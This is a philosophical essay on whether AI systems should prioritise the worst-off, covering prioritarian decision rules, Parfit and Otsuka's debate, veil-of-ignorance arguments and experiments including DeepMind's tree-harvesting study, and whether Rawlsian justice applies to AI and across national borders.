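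No prioritarian can accept both state dominance and ex ante Pareto. The Pigou-Dalton axiom implies that 50 each is better than 80 and 20. Continuity implies that 50 − ε each is also better than 80 and 20 if ε is small enough (below 5, with the square root). A sure 50 − ε each therefore has a better outcome than the coin toss whichever way the coin lands, so it is better according to state dominance. But both people expect 50 from the toss and only 50 − ε from the sure option, so the toss is better according to ex ante Pareto.

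The argument uses nothing about prioritarianism except those two axioms, so egalitarians who accept them face the same problem. Utilitarians avoid it because they don't consider 46 each better than 80 and 20. The ex post rule and the equally distributed equivalent violate ex ante Pareto, and the ex ante rule violates state dominance.

Following the ex ante rule over a series of choices can worsen everyone's prospects, as Gustafsson (2021) shows in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. This weakens the case for giving up state dominance in order to keep the rule, because the rule's advantage was that it never worsens everyone's prospects in a single choice. Suppose the alternative to the toss is 46 each, and we can still choose it after the coin has landed. Before the toss, an ex ante prioritarian plans to let the result stand, because both people expect 50. Afterwards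 there is no uncertainty left, so the same rule compares 80 and 20 with 46 each, and favours 46 each. Someone who follows the rule at every step therefore leaves both people with an expectation of 46 when they could have had 50.

One could resolve in advance to stick to the plan. Gustafsson objects that this makes everything depend on when we calculate people's expectations, and that any particular moment seems arbitrary. This is a practical problem for AI developers, who often learn after release which people a system serves badly and can still change the system.

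### The objection from one person

The best-known objection to the ex post rule comes from Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and doctors must treat her before they know which. Treatment A, for the severe impairment, would leave her well-being at 4 if she develops that impairment and at 7 if she develops the slight one. Treatment B, for the slight impairment, would leave her at 2 or 10 respectively. Her expected well-being is higher with B (6) than with A (5.5), but an ex post prioritarian who values well-being by its square root chooses A, because its expected value is 2.323 and B's is 2.288.

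Nobody else is affected, so it is hard to see for whose sake the doctors would choose the treatment that is worse for Anandi in expectation. If they choose B and she turns out to have the severe impairment, they can still tell her they did the best they could for her with what they knew.

They could not say this to Bernard in a second case, where he will certainly have the severe impairment and Chimwala will certainly have the slight one. The doctors can raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. An ex post prioritarian weighs these gains exactly as in Anandi's case. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this ignores the separateness of persons, the fact that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss. Rawls made the same complaint about utilitarianism.

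### Parfit's reply

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, starts with a case about two strangers, Tom and Ted. One has a well-being level of 10 and the other 80, and we have no idea which is which. We can raise whoever is badly off to 20, or whoever is well off to 91. The second act is better for both in expectation, by half a point each. Even so, Parfit thinks we should help the person at 10, because we know that such a person exists and that the second act would leave him there.

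Otsuka agrees about cases like this one. Parfit then considers the same case without Ted. Tom's chances and possible gains stay the same, so if he turns out to be at 10 and complains that we gambled on his being well off, it is hard to see why his complaint should be good only if Ted exists.

This is a strong reply, though the two sides are closer than they seem. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's claim about one-person cases applies only when we set aside how other people are doing. If Tom at 10 would be worse off than most people, egalitarians also have a reason to help him. The two sides then disagree about why we should help him, and Parfit proposes a test that involves no inequality. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer for one minute, which adds up to somewhat more agony in total. Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse, and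 only the prioritarian can explain why, since everyone within each hell is equally badly off.

Parfit thinks it is reasonable for a doctor choosing for an unconscious patient to be cautious, even if the patient could rationally have taken the risk. If the patient is awake and prefers the risk, respect for autonomy can be enough reason to take it.

Parfit also revises prioritarianism, arguing that it should give extra weight to people with poor prospects as well as to people who end up badly off. Suppose Jack can either live to 70 for certain or accept a treatment that gives him equal chances of living to 60 or to 90, and that the treatment is barely better on an ex post calculation. In a second case, Jack and Jill would both live to 70 without the treatment. With it, there are equal chances that Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or that Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. The possible loss is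 still 10 years and the possible gain is still 20, but the treatment now lowers Jack's life expectancy to 65 and raises Jill's to 80, whereas in the first case it raised Jack's to 75. Parfit can therefore say that the treatment is justified when only Jack is affected, but wrong when Jack bears the risk and only Jill can benefit.

Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, accepts that this hybrid view explains the difference, but objects that it still gives some priority to the bad outcome when only one person is affected. He thinks it should be permissible to give none. He argues that a person's ideally rational, self-interested preferences measure how good a prospect is for them. If so, the person would rationally prefer the prospect with the highest expected well-being, and there is no good reason to insist on another when nobody else has a claim.

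Whether state dominance and ex ante Pareto conflict here depends on how well-being is measured. A prioritarian could hold that it makes sense for Anandi to be cautious for her own sake, so that A is better for her despite its lower expected well-being. If the right degree of caution happens to follow the same function *g*, the ex post rule satisfies both principles. A prioritarian can't make this argument on Otsuka's measure, because its numbers already include whatever caution is rational.

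### Competing claims

The exchange also produced a rival theory. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, consider two visually impaired children, Albert and Bob, both at 80 on a scale where full sight is 100. Suppose that, unless we intervene, Albert has an even chance of rising to 100 or falling to 70, while Bob stays at 80. In a second case, there is an even chance that either Bob rises to 100 or Albert falls to 70, while the other child stays at 80. In both cases, the children end up at either 100 and 80 or 80 and 70. A rule based only on the final pattern, such as an egalitarian rule that measures only the inequality of outcomes, therefore treats the cases the same. Yet in the second case Albert bears a risk purely for Bob's sake and will be worse off than Bob whatever happens.

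Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think an egalitarian could explain the difference by also caring about unequal chances. Their alternative is the competing-claims view. A person has a claim only if the choice affects their interests. The claim is stronger the more they stand to gain, and the worse off they are than the people whose interests conflict with theirs. When Albert alone is at risk, his only claim is to a good enough gamble. When Bob stands to gain from Albert's risk, Albert has a claim against that risk, and the claim is stronger because he is worse off. Inequality is not bad in itself on this view, so there is no reason to level down.

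Parfit accepts the idea of claims but thinks their strength depends on how badly off a person is in absolute terms. Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, defends the comparative version but concedes that it needs modifying to handle comparisons with people the choice cannot help. *Equality or priority about competing claims?* (2022) rejects both versions, the comparative one partly because it fails for people who may never exist. *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* (2022) argues that the original case against prioritarianism rests on intuitions about the worse off that are unrelated to the separateness of persons.

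Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey point out that they have not yet worked out whether or how to add up claims when a choice affects many people, and this is the more serious gap for AI.

### Equal chances for a million people

Suppose one design for a health system gives each of a million people an independent, even chance of ending up at 80 or at 20, and a safer design puts everyone at 46. With so many people, the overall result of the first design is nearly certain, although the developer doesn't know who will do badly. About half a million people will be at 20, and the share is very unlikely to differ from half by more than 0.2 percentage points. With the square root, an ex ante prioritarian still chooses the first design, because each person's expected level is 50, while an ex post prioritarian chooses the second.

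Parfit's argument about Tom and Ted seems to me stronger at this scale, because not knowing the names of half a million people is a poor reason to discount what will happen to them. Equal chances may still count for something. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey discuss Temkin's example of two equally unequal societies, one that assigns social positions by family and one that assigns them by a lottery at birth. Temkin thinks the lottery makes the second society less unfair, though still substantially unfair. The philosopher David Wasserman doubts even this, and holds that equal chances matter only as a way of ensuring and expressing impartiality. On either view, there is a case for drawing lots when a clinic has too few places on an AI-supported programme, but a much weaker case for choosing a design that leaves half the patients at 20 on the ground that any of them might have been lucky.

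The million people might instead share a single risk, if one flaw would make the system fail for all of them. An ex post prioritarian scores this the same as a million separate risks and still prefers the sure 46. Someone who uses the equally distributed equivalent would now accept the gamble, because everyone would get the same outcome.

People's real chances may also be less equal than they look. If a system handles Chichewa badly, a Chichewa speaker in Malawi has average prospects when described only as one of its million users, but poor prospects when described by her language. An ex ante rule must include a way to choose between these descriptions.

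The choice also affects what it means for AI to benefit the worst-off. Suppose the poorest people are all at 20, and a system gives each of them a one-in-ten chance of reaching 80. Each person's expected level rises to 26, so on an ex ante view the system benefits them all. But about nine in ten will stay at 20, so those who end up worst off will be no better off than before, and the system fails the some-benefit reading if judged by outcomes.

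## Would people choose these principles for AI from behind a veil of ignorance?

Someone behind the veil of ignorance may know exactly what an AI design will do to everyone but not which of those people they are, whereas a developer doesn't know what the design will do to people. Gabriel suggested that people behind the veil might choose egalitarian or prioritarian principles for AI. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about what a rational person would choose behind it, and since the 1980s researchers have run experiments to see what people choose when they don't know their own position.

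### Three ways to choose

Suppose you must pick one of the designs from the earlier example without knowing which third of the world's people you belong to. Design A puts the three groups at 10, 60 and 130, design B at 20, 50 and 100, and design C at 22, 35 and 60.

The economist John Harsanyi would pick A. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, assumes that you have an equal chance of being each person and that a rational person maximises expected utility. Your expected utility under a design is then the average well-being it produces, which is 66.7 for A, 56.7 for B and 39 for C. Choosing by this average is a form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi defends the assumption of equal chances partly on moral grounds, because it gives everyone's interests the same weight in advance.

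Rawls's argument points towards C. He denied that people behind the veil could assign any probability to being a particular person, and he thought ignorance alone was no reason to treat the chances as equal. In that situation it can be rational to follow the maximin rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls used this rule, which is meant for one person facing unknown odds, to argue for the difference principle, which is about how to distribute goods among many people.

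Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd. In his example, you must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires you to fly there tomorrow. Because the plane might crash, following maximin means staying in New York, however small the risk and however much you want the other job. He also argued that nobody can really avoid using probabilities. A person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person in society, and he saw no justification for this.

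Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad rule for ordinary life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it made sense under three conditions: people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the option it selects has a worst outcome they can live with and they care relatively little about gaining more, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. He later said that the last two conditions matter most. Behind the veil, people choose the basic structure of their society once and for all, and they could lose their liberties or their livelihood if the result is bad. Rawls denied that this argument assumes people are timid. Even someone who loves gambling has reason to be careful here, since they might otherwise be born into a society that forbids gambling.

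If life at 10 is intolerable and life at 20 is acceptable, these conditions give people a reason to avoid design A, but not to prefer C to B, because the worst outcome of B is acceptable too. Rawls used this argument mainly against principles that guarantee no minimum, and argued separately for the difference principle. The conditions also fit some AI systems poorly. For example, people can replace a bad personal assistant, so a choice about one is neither final nor especially grave.

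Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that people behind the veil would reject Rawls's difference principle even if they had no probabilities about who they are. Like the ex post prioritarian rule, a difference principle that looks at final outcomes can select an option that gives everyone a worse prospect. For example, it prefers giving Alice and Bob 2 each for certain to a coin toss that gives one of them 5 and the other 1, although the toss has an expected value of 3 for each of them. People behind the veil can therefore see that the principle would be against their interests whether they turn out to be Alice or Bob.

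Rawls favoured a version based on people's expectations, which would allow the coin toss. The example is more awkward for anyone who judges AI by where the worst-off actually end up, as ex post prioritarians do, and also claims that self-interested people would agree to this standard.

### A cautious chooser

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between the two. She accepts Harsanyi's equal chances but not his view of risk. She thinks a rational person may give a benefit less weight than its probability. A risk function *r(p)* gives the weight of a benefit that a person has probability *p* of receiving. For Harsanyi's chooser, *r(p)* = *p*. A cautious chooser might have *r(p)* = *p*², so that a benefit with a probability of one half counts for a quarter of its value.

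Under design A, you are certain to get at least 10. You have a two-thirds chance of getting at least 50 more, and a one-third chance of getting another 70. With *r(p)* = *p*², A is worth 10 + (4/9 × 50) + (1/9 × 70), or 40. By the same method, B is worth 38.9 and C is worth 30.6, so this chooser still picks A. A more cautious chooser, with *r(p)* = *p*³, picks B, and one with *r(p)* = *p*⁶ picks C.

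Reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, so Buchak needs to explain whose attitude counts. She imagines that an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder. Heat will help greatly if the cause is a muscle spasm but will bring intense pain if it is a pulled muscle. Ice is safer but does less good. You might reasonably try heat on yourself, but you should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Buchak concludes that when we choose for such people we should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, and that people behind the veil should do the same.

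The result is a generalized Gini rule, which Buchak calls relative prioritarianism. Her argument does not specify how cautious the most cautious reasonable person is, so it leaves open whether the rule selects A, B or C. Prioritarians face the same problem when they choose γ.

| | Chance of being each person | Attitude to risk | Resulting principle | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Equal | Neutral | Highest average well-being | A |
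| Buchak | Equal | The most cautious that is reasonable | Average weighted towards lower ranks | A, B or C |
| Rawls | Unknown | Caution because of the stakes | Difference principle | C |

*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that, once outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's method recommends some choices that go against everyone's rational preferences and others that are sure to produce a worse distribution. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) defends Rawls and rejects both Buchak's assumption of equal chances and her account of caution, at least for the question Rawls was asking about society.

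Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is about moral ideals rather than technical questions in decision theory. Assuming an equal chance of being anyone expresses an impersonal concern for the sum of everyone's utility, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity. This seems right, and it means the veil is unlikely to settle which principle AI should follow, because people who disagree about the principle will often disagree about how to set up the veil.

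### The tree-harvesting experiment

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), by a DeepMind team that included Gabriel. The team recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields. The fields ranged from very sparse to very dense, and a bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus. An AI assistant could add to the harvest, and the participant chose which of two principles it would follow.

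Under the first principle, the assistant would "collect as many trees as possible". It would work mainly in the dense fields, where it could harvest more, and so help the people who were already ahead. Under the second, which the researchers call prioritarian, it would collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Participants in the veil condition chose a principle before they learned which field they had, while those in the control condition chose afterwards.

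The table compares the two conditions using odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2.6 means the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. For example, if half of the control group had chosen it, about 72% of the veil group would have.

| Study | Version of the game | People recruited | Odds ratio for the prioritarian choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Described in words and charts | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
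| 2 | Same game, larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Played in real time with an avatar | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect (P = .21) |

Studies 2 and 3 give the best estimates of the effect's size because they were much larger and preregistered. Study 1's estimate of 9.3 has a very wide interval and is probably too high.

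In Study 5, participants still saw bar charts of what each principle would do for each player, but without the words about helping the disadvantaged, the veil made no detectable difference. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a verbal description to reason morally about a principle. Another possibility is that the phrase "most disadvantaged" is loaded and may lead people to choose the answer that sounds decent. With only 196 people left in the analysis, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Whatever the explanation, Gabriel and McKee (2023) overstate the finding in *How can we build human values into AI?*, where they tell general readers that the pattern appeared in all five variations.

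### Did people stand by their choice?

Rawls hoped that people would still accept their principles once the veil was gone. To test this, the researchers gave each participant a new field after the game and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in people whose principle had helped them in the game but would not help them in their new field.

In study 2, some people chose the prioritarian principle, received help in a sparse field, and then drew a dense one. Of these, 66% in the veil group chose the same principle again, compared with 30% in the control group. Among people who chose to maximise and then moved from a dense field to a sparse one, 29% in the veil group and 33% in the control group repeated their choice. So participants behind the veil were more likely to stick with the principle that helped the disadvantaged, but not with the maximising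 one. Studies 1 and 3 also found that people in the veil group were more likely to repeat a choice that would now leave them worse off, while studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference.

The gap between 66% and 30% does not show that the veil strengthened anyone's convictions. Control participants in sparse fields knew that the prioritarian principle would pay them more, so many may have chosen it for the money and dropped it when it no longer paid them more. People behind the veil could not have chosen it for that reason. The two groups asked to choose again may therefore have had different motives from the start. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up little by keeping their original choice.

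### Fairness, caution and politics

Weidinger and colleagues think people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more out of fairness than out of fear of being the worst-off themselves. They asked participants to explain their choice, and raters who did not know who had been behind the veil marked each answer that mentioned fairness or equality. In study 1, these mentions accounted for 51.2% of the variation in what people behind the veil chose, on a standard measure of statistical fit. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, a liberal-conservative scale for 2.5% and a left-right scale for 1.0%.

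The weak effect of politics is encouraging for anyone who wants principles that people of different parties could accept. The comparison between fairness and risk is less convincing. Participants explained their choices afterward, and people who have just helped the disadvantaged would naturally say they wanted to be fair. A risk questionnaire measures a general trait, so we would expect it to predict a single choice much less well than those explanations do, even if caution influenced the choice.

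Two of the smaller studies are harder to interpret. In study 5, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group did, but they were not significantly more likely to choose the prioritarian principle. In study 4, people behind the veil favoured that principle even though they knew the other players were bots, which are hard to treat unfairly. Mentions of fairness still predicted their choices better than attitudes to risk did (29.8% against 8.9%). Perhaps people try to be fair out of habit even where it has no point, or some of them were being cautious and described their caution as fairness.

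Earlier experiments also suggest that caution is only part of the explanation. Weidinger and colleagues cite the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, who found that participants behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected other people than when it affected only themselves.

### Two options are too few

The results are good evidence that some people become more willing to direct an AI system to help the disadvantaged when they don't know their own position, but much weaker evidence for any particular principle of justice.

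The game offered no principle of equal benefits and no guaranteed minimum. The researchers describe its "prioritarian" option as maximising the minimum outcome in the group, which is maximin and not quite prioritarianism. Egalitarians, sufficientarians, followers of Rawls and prioritarians who give the worst-off much more weight could all have chosen it over helping the players who were already ahead. Prioritarians who give the worst-off only slightly more weight might have rejected it. We therefore can't infer from the choice which of these views the participants held, or how much they would have let others lose to help the worst-off.

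The stakes were also tiny, since the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50 and the team paid everyone the maximum in the end. Rawls argued for caution because the choice was so serious, and a game with such small stakes cannot test his argument. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had completed at least 200 earlier studies on the online platform Prolific. They also chose alone, whereas Rawls imagined people who must reach agreement.

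The game's most serious limitation as evidence for Gabriel's global condition is that the worst-off person was a player with a sparse field in a group of four. Someone who would help that player might not give the same priority to a stranger in another country, and there is disagreement about whether a veil should cover the whole world.

### Groups that choose a floor

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had already run experiments with more options. In Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, students chose among four rules for distributing income: maximise the lowest income (the researchers' version of the difference principle), maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom.

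The students first had to pass a test on the principles. They then practised choosing a principle alone, and after each choice they drew a slip from a bag that assigned them an income class and showed what they would have earned under the other principles. Finally, they met in groups and tried to agree on one principle before learning their own income class.

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports that 78% of all groups chose a floor. Of 356 participants with usable answers, 275 belonged to groups that chose an average with a floor, 49 to groups that chose the highest average, 27 to groups that limited the gap, and only 5 to groups that chose the difference principle. Colleagues who repeated the experiment in Poland got similar results, with 9 of 12 groups choosing a floor, compared with all 14 North American groups under the same conditions.

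The discussions show why the difference principle was so unpopular. Students wanted to protect the poor, but they also worried about weakening incentives to work and taking away what others had earned. One warned that a floor set too high would be "kind of like maximizing the floor". The groups disagreed on how high the floor should be. More than half of the floors were between $10,000 and $14,000, but one was as low as $2,000 and others reached $24,000.

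Caution explained little here too. The 1987 paper compared students' willingness to take risks with their support for each principle and found only one weak correlation. Unexpectedly, students who were more willing to gamble gave slightly more support to the difference principle.

These findings are compatible with the results of the tree game. A participant who wanted a floor and then as many trees as possible could not express that preference, and might have chosen to help the worst-off player because that player's harvest looked too small. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles for AI. The settings also differ in that players in the tree game received their fields by chance and the AI did the extra work, so nobody could complain that the assistant was giving away what they had earned. People might feel differently about an AI system that some of them had built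 or paid for.

A floor also fits Rawls's argument about unacceptable outcomes better than the difference principle does, because a guaranteed minimum already prevents those outcomes. In his introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls accepted that a reasonable liberal view could replace the difference principle with one that improves general well-being while guaranteeing everyone an adequate minimum.

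For AI, a floor of 15 would rule out design A, which leaves the worst-off at 10, and would then favor B over C because B does more for everyone else. A worldwide floor would require more than token gains for people below it, but not the greatest possible benefit to the worst-off. The veil experiments therefore give more support to a substantial version of the some-benefit reading than to the strong principle in Gabriel's paper.

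### Would people elsewhere choose the same?

Researchers have run veil experiments on income and social justice in several countries, including India, Sweden, South Korea, Poland and the United States. Weidinger and colleagues describe the results as fairly stable across cultures, but they still want to know whether their findings about AI hold elsewhere. Interviewed for PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the team also called for tests with other, more specific AI applications.

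As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the AI experiment with people in other countries. Some researchers have instead run veil-of-ignorance experiments on language models. Dong, Ma and colleagues, for example, found that some models leaned towards equality and others towards utilitarian or riskier choices.

Even a successful replication could not settle the question alone. Members of the DeepMind team wrote in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* that principles for AI need democratically legitimate procedures, and that priority for the worst-off is a good starting point. To be fair, such a procedure would have to include the very poor, and a sample of experienced British survey-takers cannot represent them.

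## Do principles of justice apply to AI systems, and across national borders?

Rawls wrote his principles for the main institutions of one society, while Gabriel's condition concerns AI systems and the worst-off people anywhere on Earth. So someone who argues from Rawls to the condition needs a view about what people behind the veil would choose, and must also defend two claims that philosophers dispute: that principles for institutions apply to AI, and that principles for one society apply to the whole world.

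### AI inside major institutions

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, according to Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Gabriel argues that technology is part of what Rawls called the basic structure of society. A welfare office, for example, consists of officials, rules and the software that helps decide who qualifies for support, so new software can change who gets money even if the law stays the same.

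AI now plays this sort of role in many institutions. Courts use risk scores to decide on bail and parole, governments use algorithms to allocate welfare and public housing, and lenders use them to decide who gets a mortgage. These systems can also change what they measure. Gabriel, borrowing a comparison from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, writes that an engineer's study of a bridge does not change the bridge, but a lender who labels a borrower risky and charges more for the loan makes a default more likely.

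On Rawls's theory, principles of distributive justice can apply to a practice for two reasons, and Gabriel thinks both now apply to AI in these institutions. First, the practice may help to maintain "background justice". Even if every sale, loan and job contract is fair on its own, together they can produce so much inequality that some people have to accept whatever the rich and powerful offer. A just society needs institutions that counteract this, and AI increasingly affects how those institutions treat each person. Second, the practice may profoundly affect people's life chances, as an AI system does when it ends someone's food subsidy or denies them housing.

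Gabriel draws two standards from the difference principle. Under the minimum standard, an AI system fails a key requirement of justice if its use in a social practice leaves the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms, however efficient it is. Under the full standard, the system must make them at least as well off as any alternative design would. These are close to the no-harm and greatest-benefit readings of the requirement. Both standards apply to what Rawls called primary goods, which include the social conditions for self-respect as well as income and wealth. A benefits system that pays everyone correctly but treats every claimant as a likely fraud could therefore fail.

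Gabriel is much firmer here than he was in 2020, when he left the choice of principles to a fair process. He now writes that where AI forms part of major institutions, the goal of alignment "is not an open question". But his claim is also narrower, because it concerns the least advantaged members of the society or system in question, who may be well off by global standards. A British benefits system could fully meet the standard without helping anyone outside Britain.

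Gabriel is also less sure that the principles apply to AI outside these institutions, such as search engines and recommendation systems. He thinks these systems probably have profound effects, because they influence what people believe and want. But it is less clear whether they matter for background justice, and he calls the case for extending the principles to them "somewhat inconclusive". His hesitation makes sense only if profound effects alone are not enough to make the principles apply, which the essay does not settle. General-purpose chatbots make the question harder, because the same model can help one person plan a holiday and another decide a welfare claim.

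Even if a system falls outside the basic structure, Gabriel thinks its public use must be compatible with justice. Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, but he thought a just society must still organise them so that citizens keep a fair chance of political influence. Similarly, Gabriel suggests that developers have duties to support just institutions and not to subvert them. This is a much weaker demand than maximising the benefit to the worst-off, and a film-recommendation system could meet it without doing anything for poor people.

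### Do private companies count?

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and Rawls's remarks on whether such companies belong to the basic structure partly contradict each other. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (Westerstrand, 2024) describes two interpretations. Abraham Singer defends the coercive account, in which the basic structure includes only institutions that can use legal force, so private corporations fall outside it. Blanc and Al-Amoudi defend the profound-effects account, in which an institution belongs if it affects people's lives deeply enough.

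Westerstrand treats every organisation that provides or deploys AI as subject to principles of justice, whether it is a company, a charity or a government. Her reasons are that these organisations profoundly affect people's lives, can limit people's ability to act as free and equal, and help to secure just background conditions. She turns Rawls's principles into guidelines, ranked by priority. First, AI must respect basic liberties, which rules out mass surveillance even if it would benefit the least advantaged. Second, AI must not harm people's opportunities. Third, any inequality that AI affects must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

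Her example for the last guideline is a bank that uses AI to predict which borrowers will default. Even if the bank has removed the system's biases and violates nobody's liberties, the system does not meet the guideline if it mainly benefits the shareholders and does nothing to improve the position of the least advantaged. Westerstrand suggests that companies could refuse to release any system that fails this test.

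Her starting point seems too broad. Credit scoring may have profound effects, but many organisations use AI for purposes as minor as sorting photographs, and her three reasons do not apply to those uses. Someone who accepts the coercive account can also reach many of the same conclusions. Property law, taxation and competition law belong to the basic structure, so legislators must design them to benefit the least advantaged, and these laws determine what AI companies may do and how much of their profit they keep. Within one country, the dispute is therefore mostly about whether companies or legislators should act. It matters more between countries, because there is no world legislature to set the rules if companies have no duties of their own.

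Westerstrand says she wrote her guidelines with liberal democracies in mind. Many AI companies operate under several legal systems, some of them undemocratic, and she doubts that Rawls's theory can guide them there. She also asks whether it would be right to subject every nation to a Western liberal framework.

### Why Rawls rejected a global difference principle

Rawls thought the difference principle applied only within a state. He set out his view of international justice in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) discusses in detail. He imagined a second original position, in which the parties represent peoples instead of individuals and do not know how large, rich or powerful their own people is. They agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and help peoples whose circumstances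 prevent them from having a just or decent government. They do not adopt a difference principle, because each people wants only enough resources to sustain good institutions.

The duty to help is therefore limited. Suppose a country has no working courts or tax office. Richer countries might have to provide money or training, and perhaps AI systems that keep land records. Once the country can sustain decent institutions, the duty ends, even if its people are still far poorer than others. The difference principle has no such cutoff. It would require further change as long as another arrangement could make the worst-off better off.

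Rawls gave several reasons for treating the two cases differently. He believed a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. Peoples make their own decisions about saving, education and population, and he thought making one people compensate another for the results would fail to respect those decisions. He also denied that the world has a basic structure like that of a state, with institutions separate from the peoples who agree to cooperate.

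The argument from respect for decisions is weak when individuals had no part in them. Rawls accepted some undemocratic societies as decent, and people in them could be poor because of policies they had no power to change. The argument is weaker still for some disadvantages that AI brings. Language models usually work better in languages with more training text, and although a country can decide to spend more on schools, it cannot easily make its language as widely written as English.

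Rawls thought rich countries must help others until everyone lives under decent institutions. He also thought inequalities between peoples are unjust if they undermine fair relations, for example by preventing peoples from negotiating treaties as equals. These duties would support transferring a substantial amount of useful technology to some very poor countries, but they would not require that the world's worst-off benefit as much as possible.

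### Coercion and reciprocity

Other philosophers have tried to explain why egalitarian duties should stop at the border, and Michael Blake's explanation is based on coercion. A state's legal system determines what people own, which contracts are valid and what happens to those who disobey, and people cannot simply opt out. Blake argues that a state can justify this power over autonomous people only if it distributes goods in an egalitarian way. Since no comparable legal system governs everyone on Earth, he concludes that people in different countries do not owe one another the same justification. He still thinks international principles should help ensure that everyone lives in a legitimate state.

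Thomas Nagel goes further, arguing that equality matters among citizens because the state coerces them in their own name, so that they share responsibility for its laws. No international institution does this. In his view, people have humanitarian duties to prevent starvation and violence anywhere, but these are not duties of justice. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel summarise his thesis in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006) as the claim that there is no justice outside the state, and so no global justice without a global state.

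Cohen and Sabel reply that international bodies also make rules that people cannot realistically avoid. A country can formally leave the World Trade Organization, but it would risk losing access to the markets its people depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by Arash Abizadeh, who points out that states use force at their borders against people who are not their citizens. These examples show that coercion crosses borders, but they less clearly justify equal shares. If a trade rule is unfair to poor countries, the obvious remedy is to change the rule, and we can see why the rule is wrong without a global difference principle.

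Andrea Sangiovanni holds that people owe one another egalitarian shares because they jointly sustain the state's ability to provide basic collective goods, such as physical security and a stable system of property, not because the state coerces them. Citizens who pay taxes and obey the law make it possible for others to earn and keep their incomes, so they deserve a fair return. People in other countries do not contribute in the same way. If global institutions also produce collective goods, egalitarian duties might apply to those goods, but not to everything people have.

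Sangiovanni's argument combines a moral claim about what people owe to those who sustain such goods with a factual claim about who sustains them. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, accepts the moral claim for the sake of argument but rejects the factual one, and rejecting it points towards egalitarian duties across borders. On this approach, the scope of justice can grow as people in different countries depend more on one another.

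### The case for a global difference principle

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge used Rawls's own theory to argue that his principles of justice should apply across national borders. Rawls wanted to stop inequalities from depending on morally arbitrary facts about people, such as the class they were born into. Nobody chooses their country of birth either, and Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", comparable to race, gender and social class. Beitz added that international trade and its institutions already form a system of cooperation whose rules distribute large benefits. He concluded that people behind the veil of ignorance should not know their nationality, and would then choose principles for the whole world.

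Brian Barry objected that trade is the wrong kind of relationship to make principles of justice apply across borders. People have traded pottery and ornaments since prehistoric times, and the spice trade did not turn East and West into a single cooperative enterprise. This is a good reply to the view that trade alone is enough, but it has less force against the argument about birth, which would be just as strong if countries hardly traded.

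Pogge later made a different argument, that rich countries actively harm the global poor. International rules allow whoever controls a country to sell its resources and borrow in its name, so they reward dictators and encourage coups. If rich countries impose rules that keep people in severe poverty, they violate a duty that almost everyone accepts, the duty not to harm others. Critics asked what Pogge was comparing the present world with. Mathias Risse pointed out that most people in history were extremely poor, so contact with rich countries may have left the poor better off than they would otherwise have been. Pogge answers that the present rules should be compared with feasible alternatives that would produce less deprivation.

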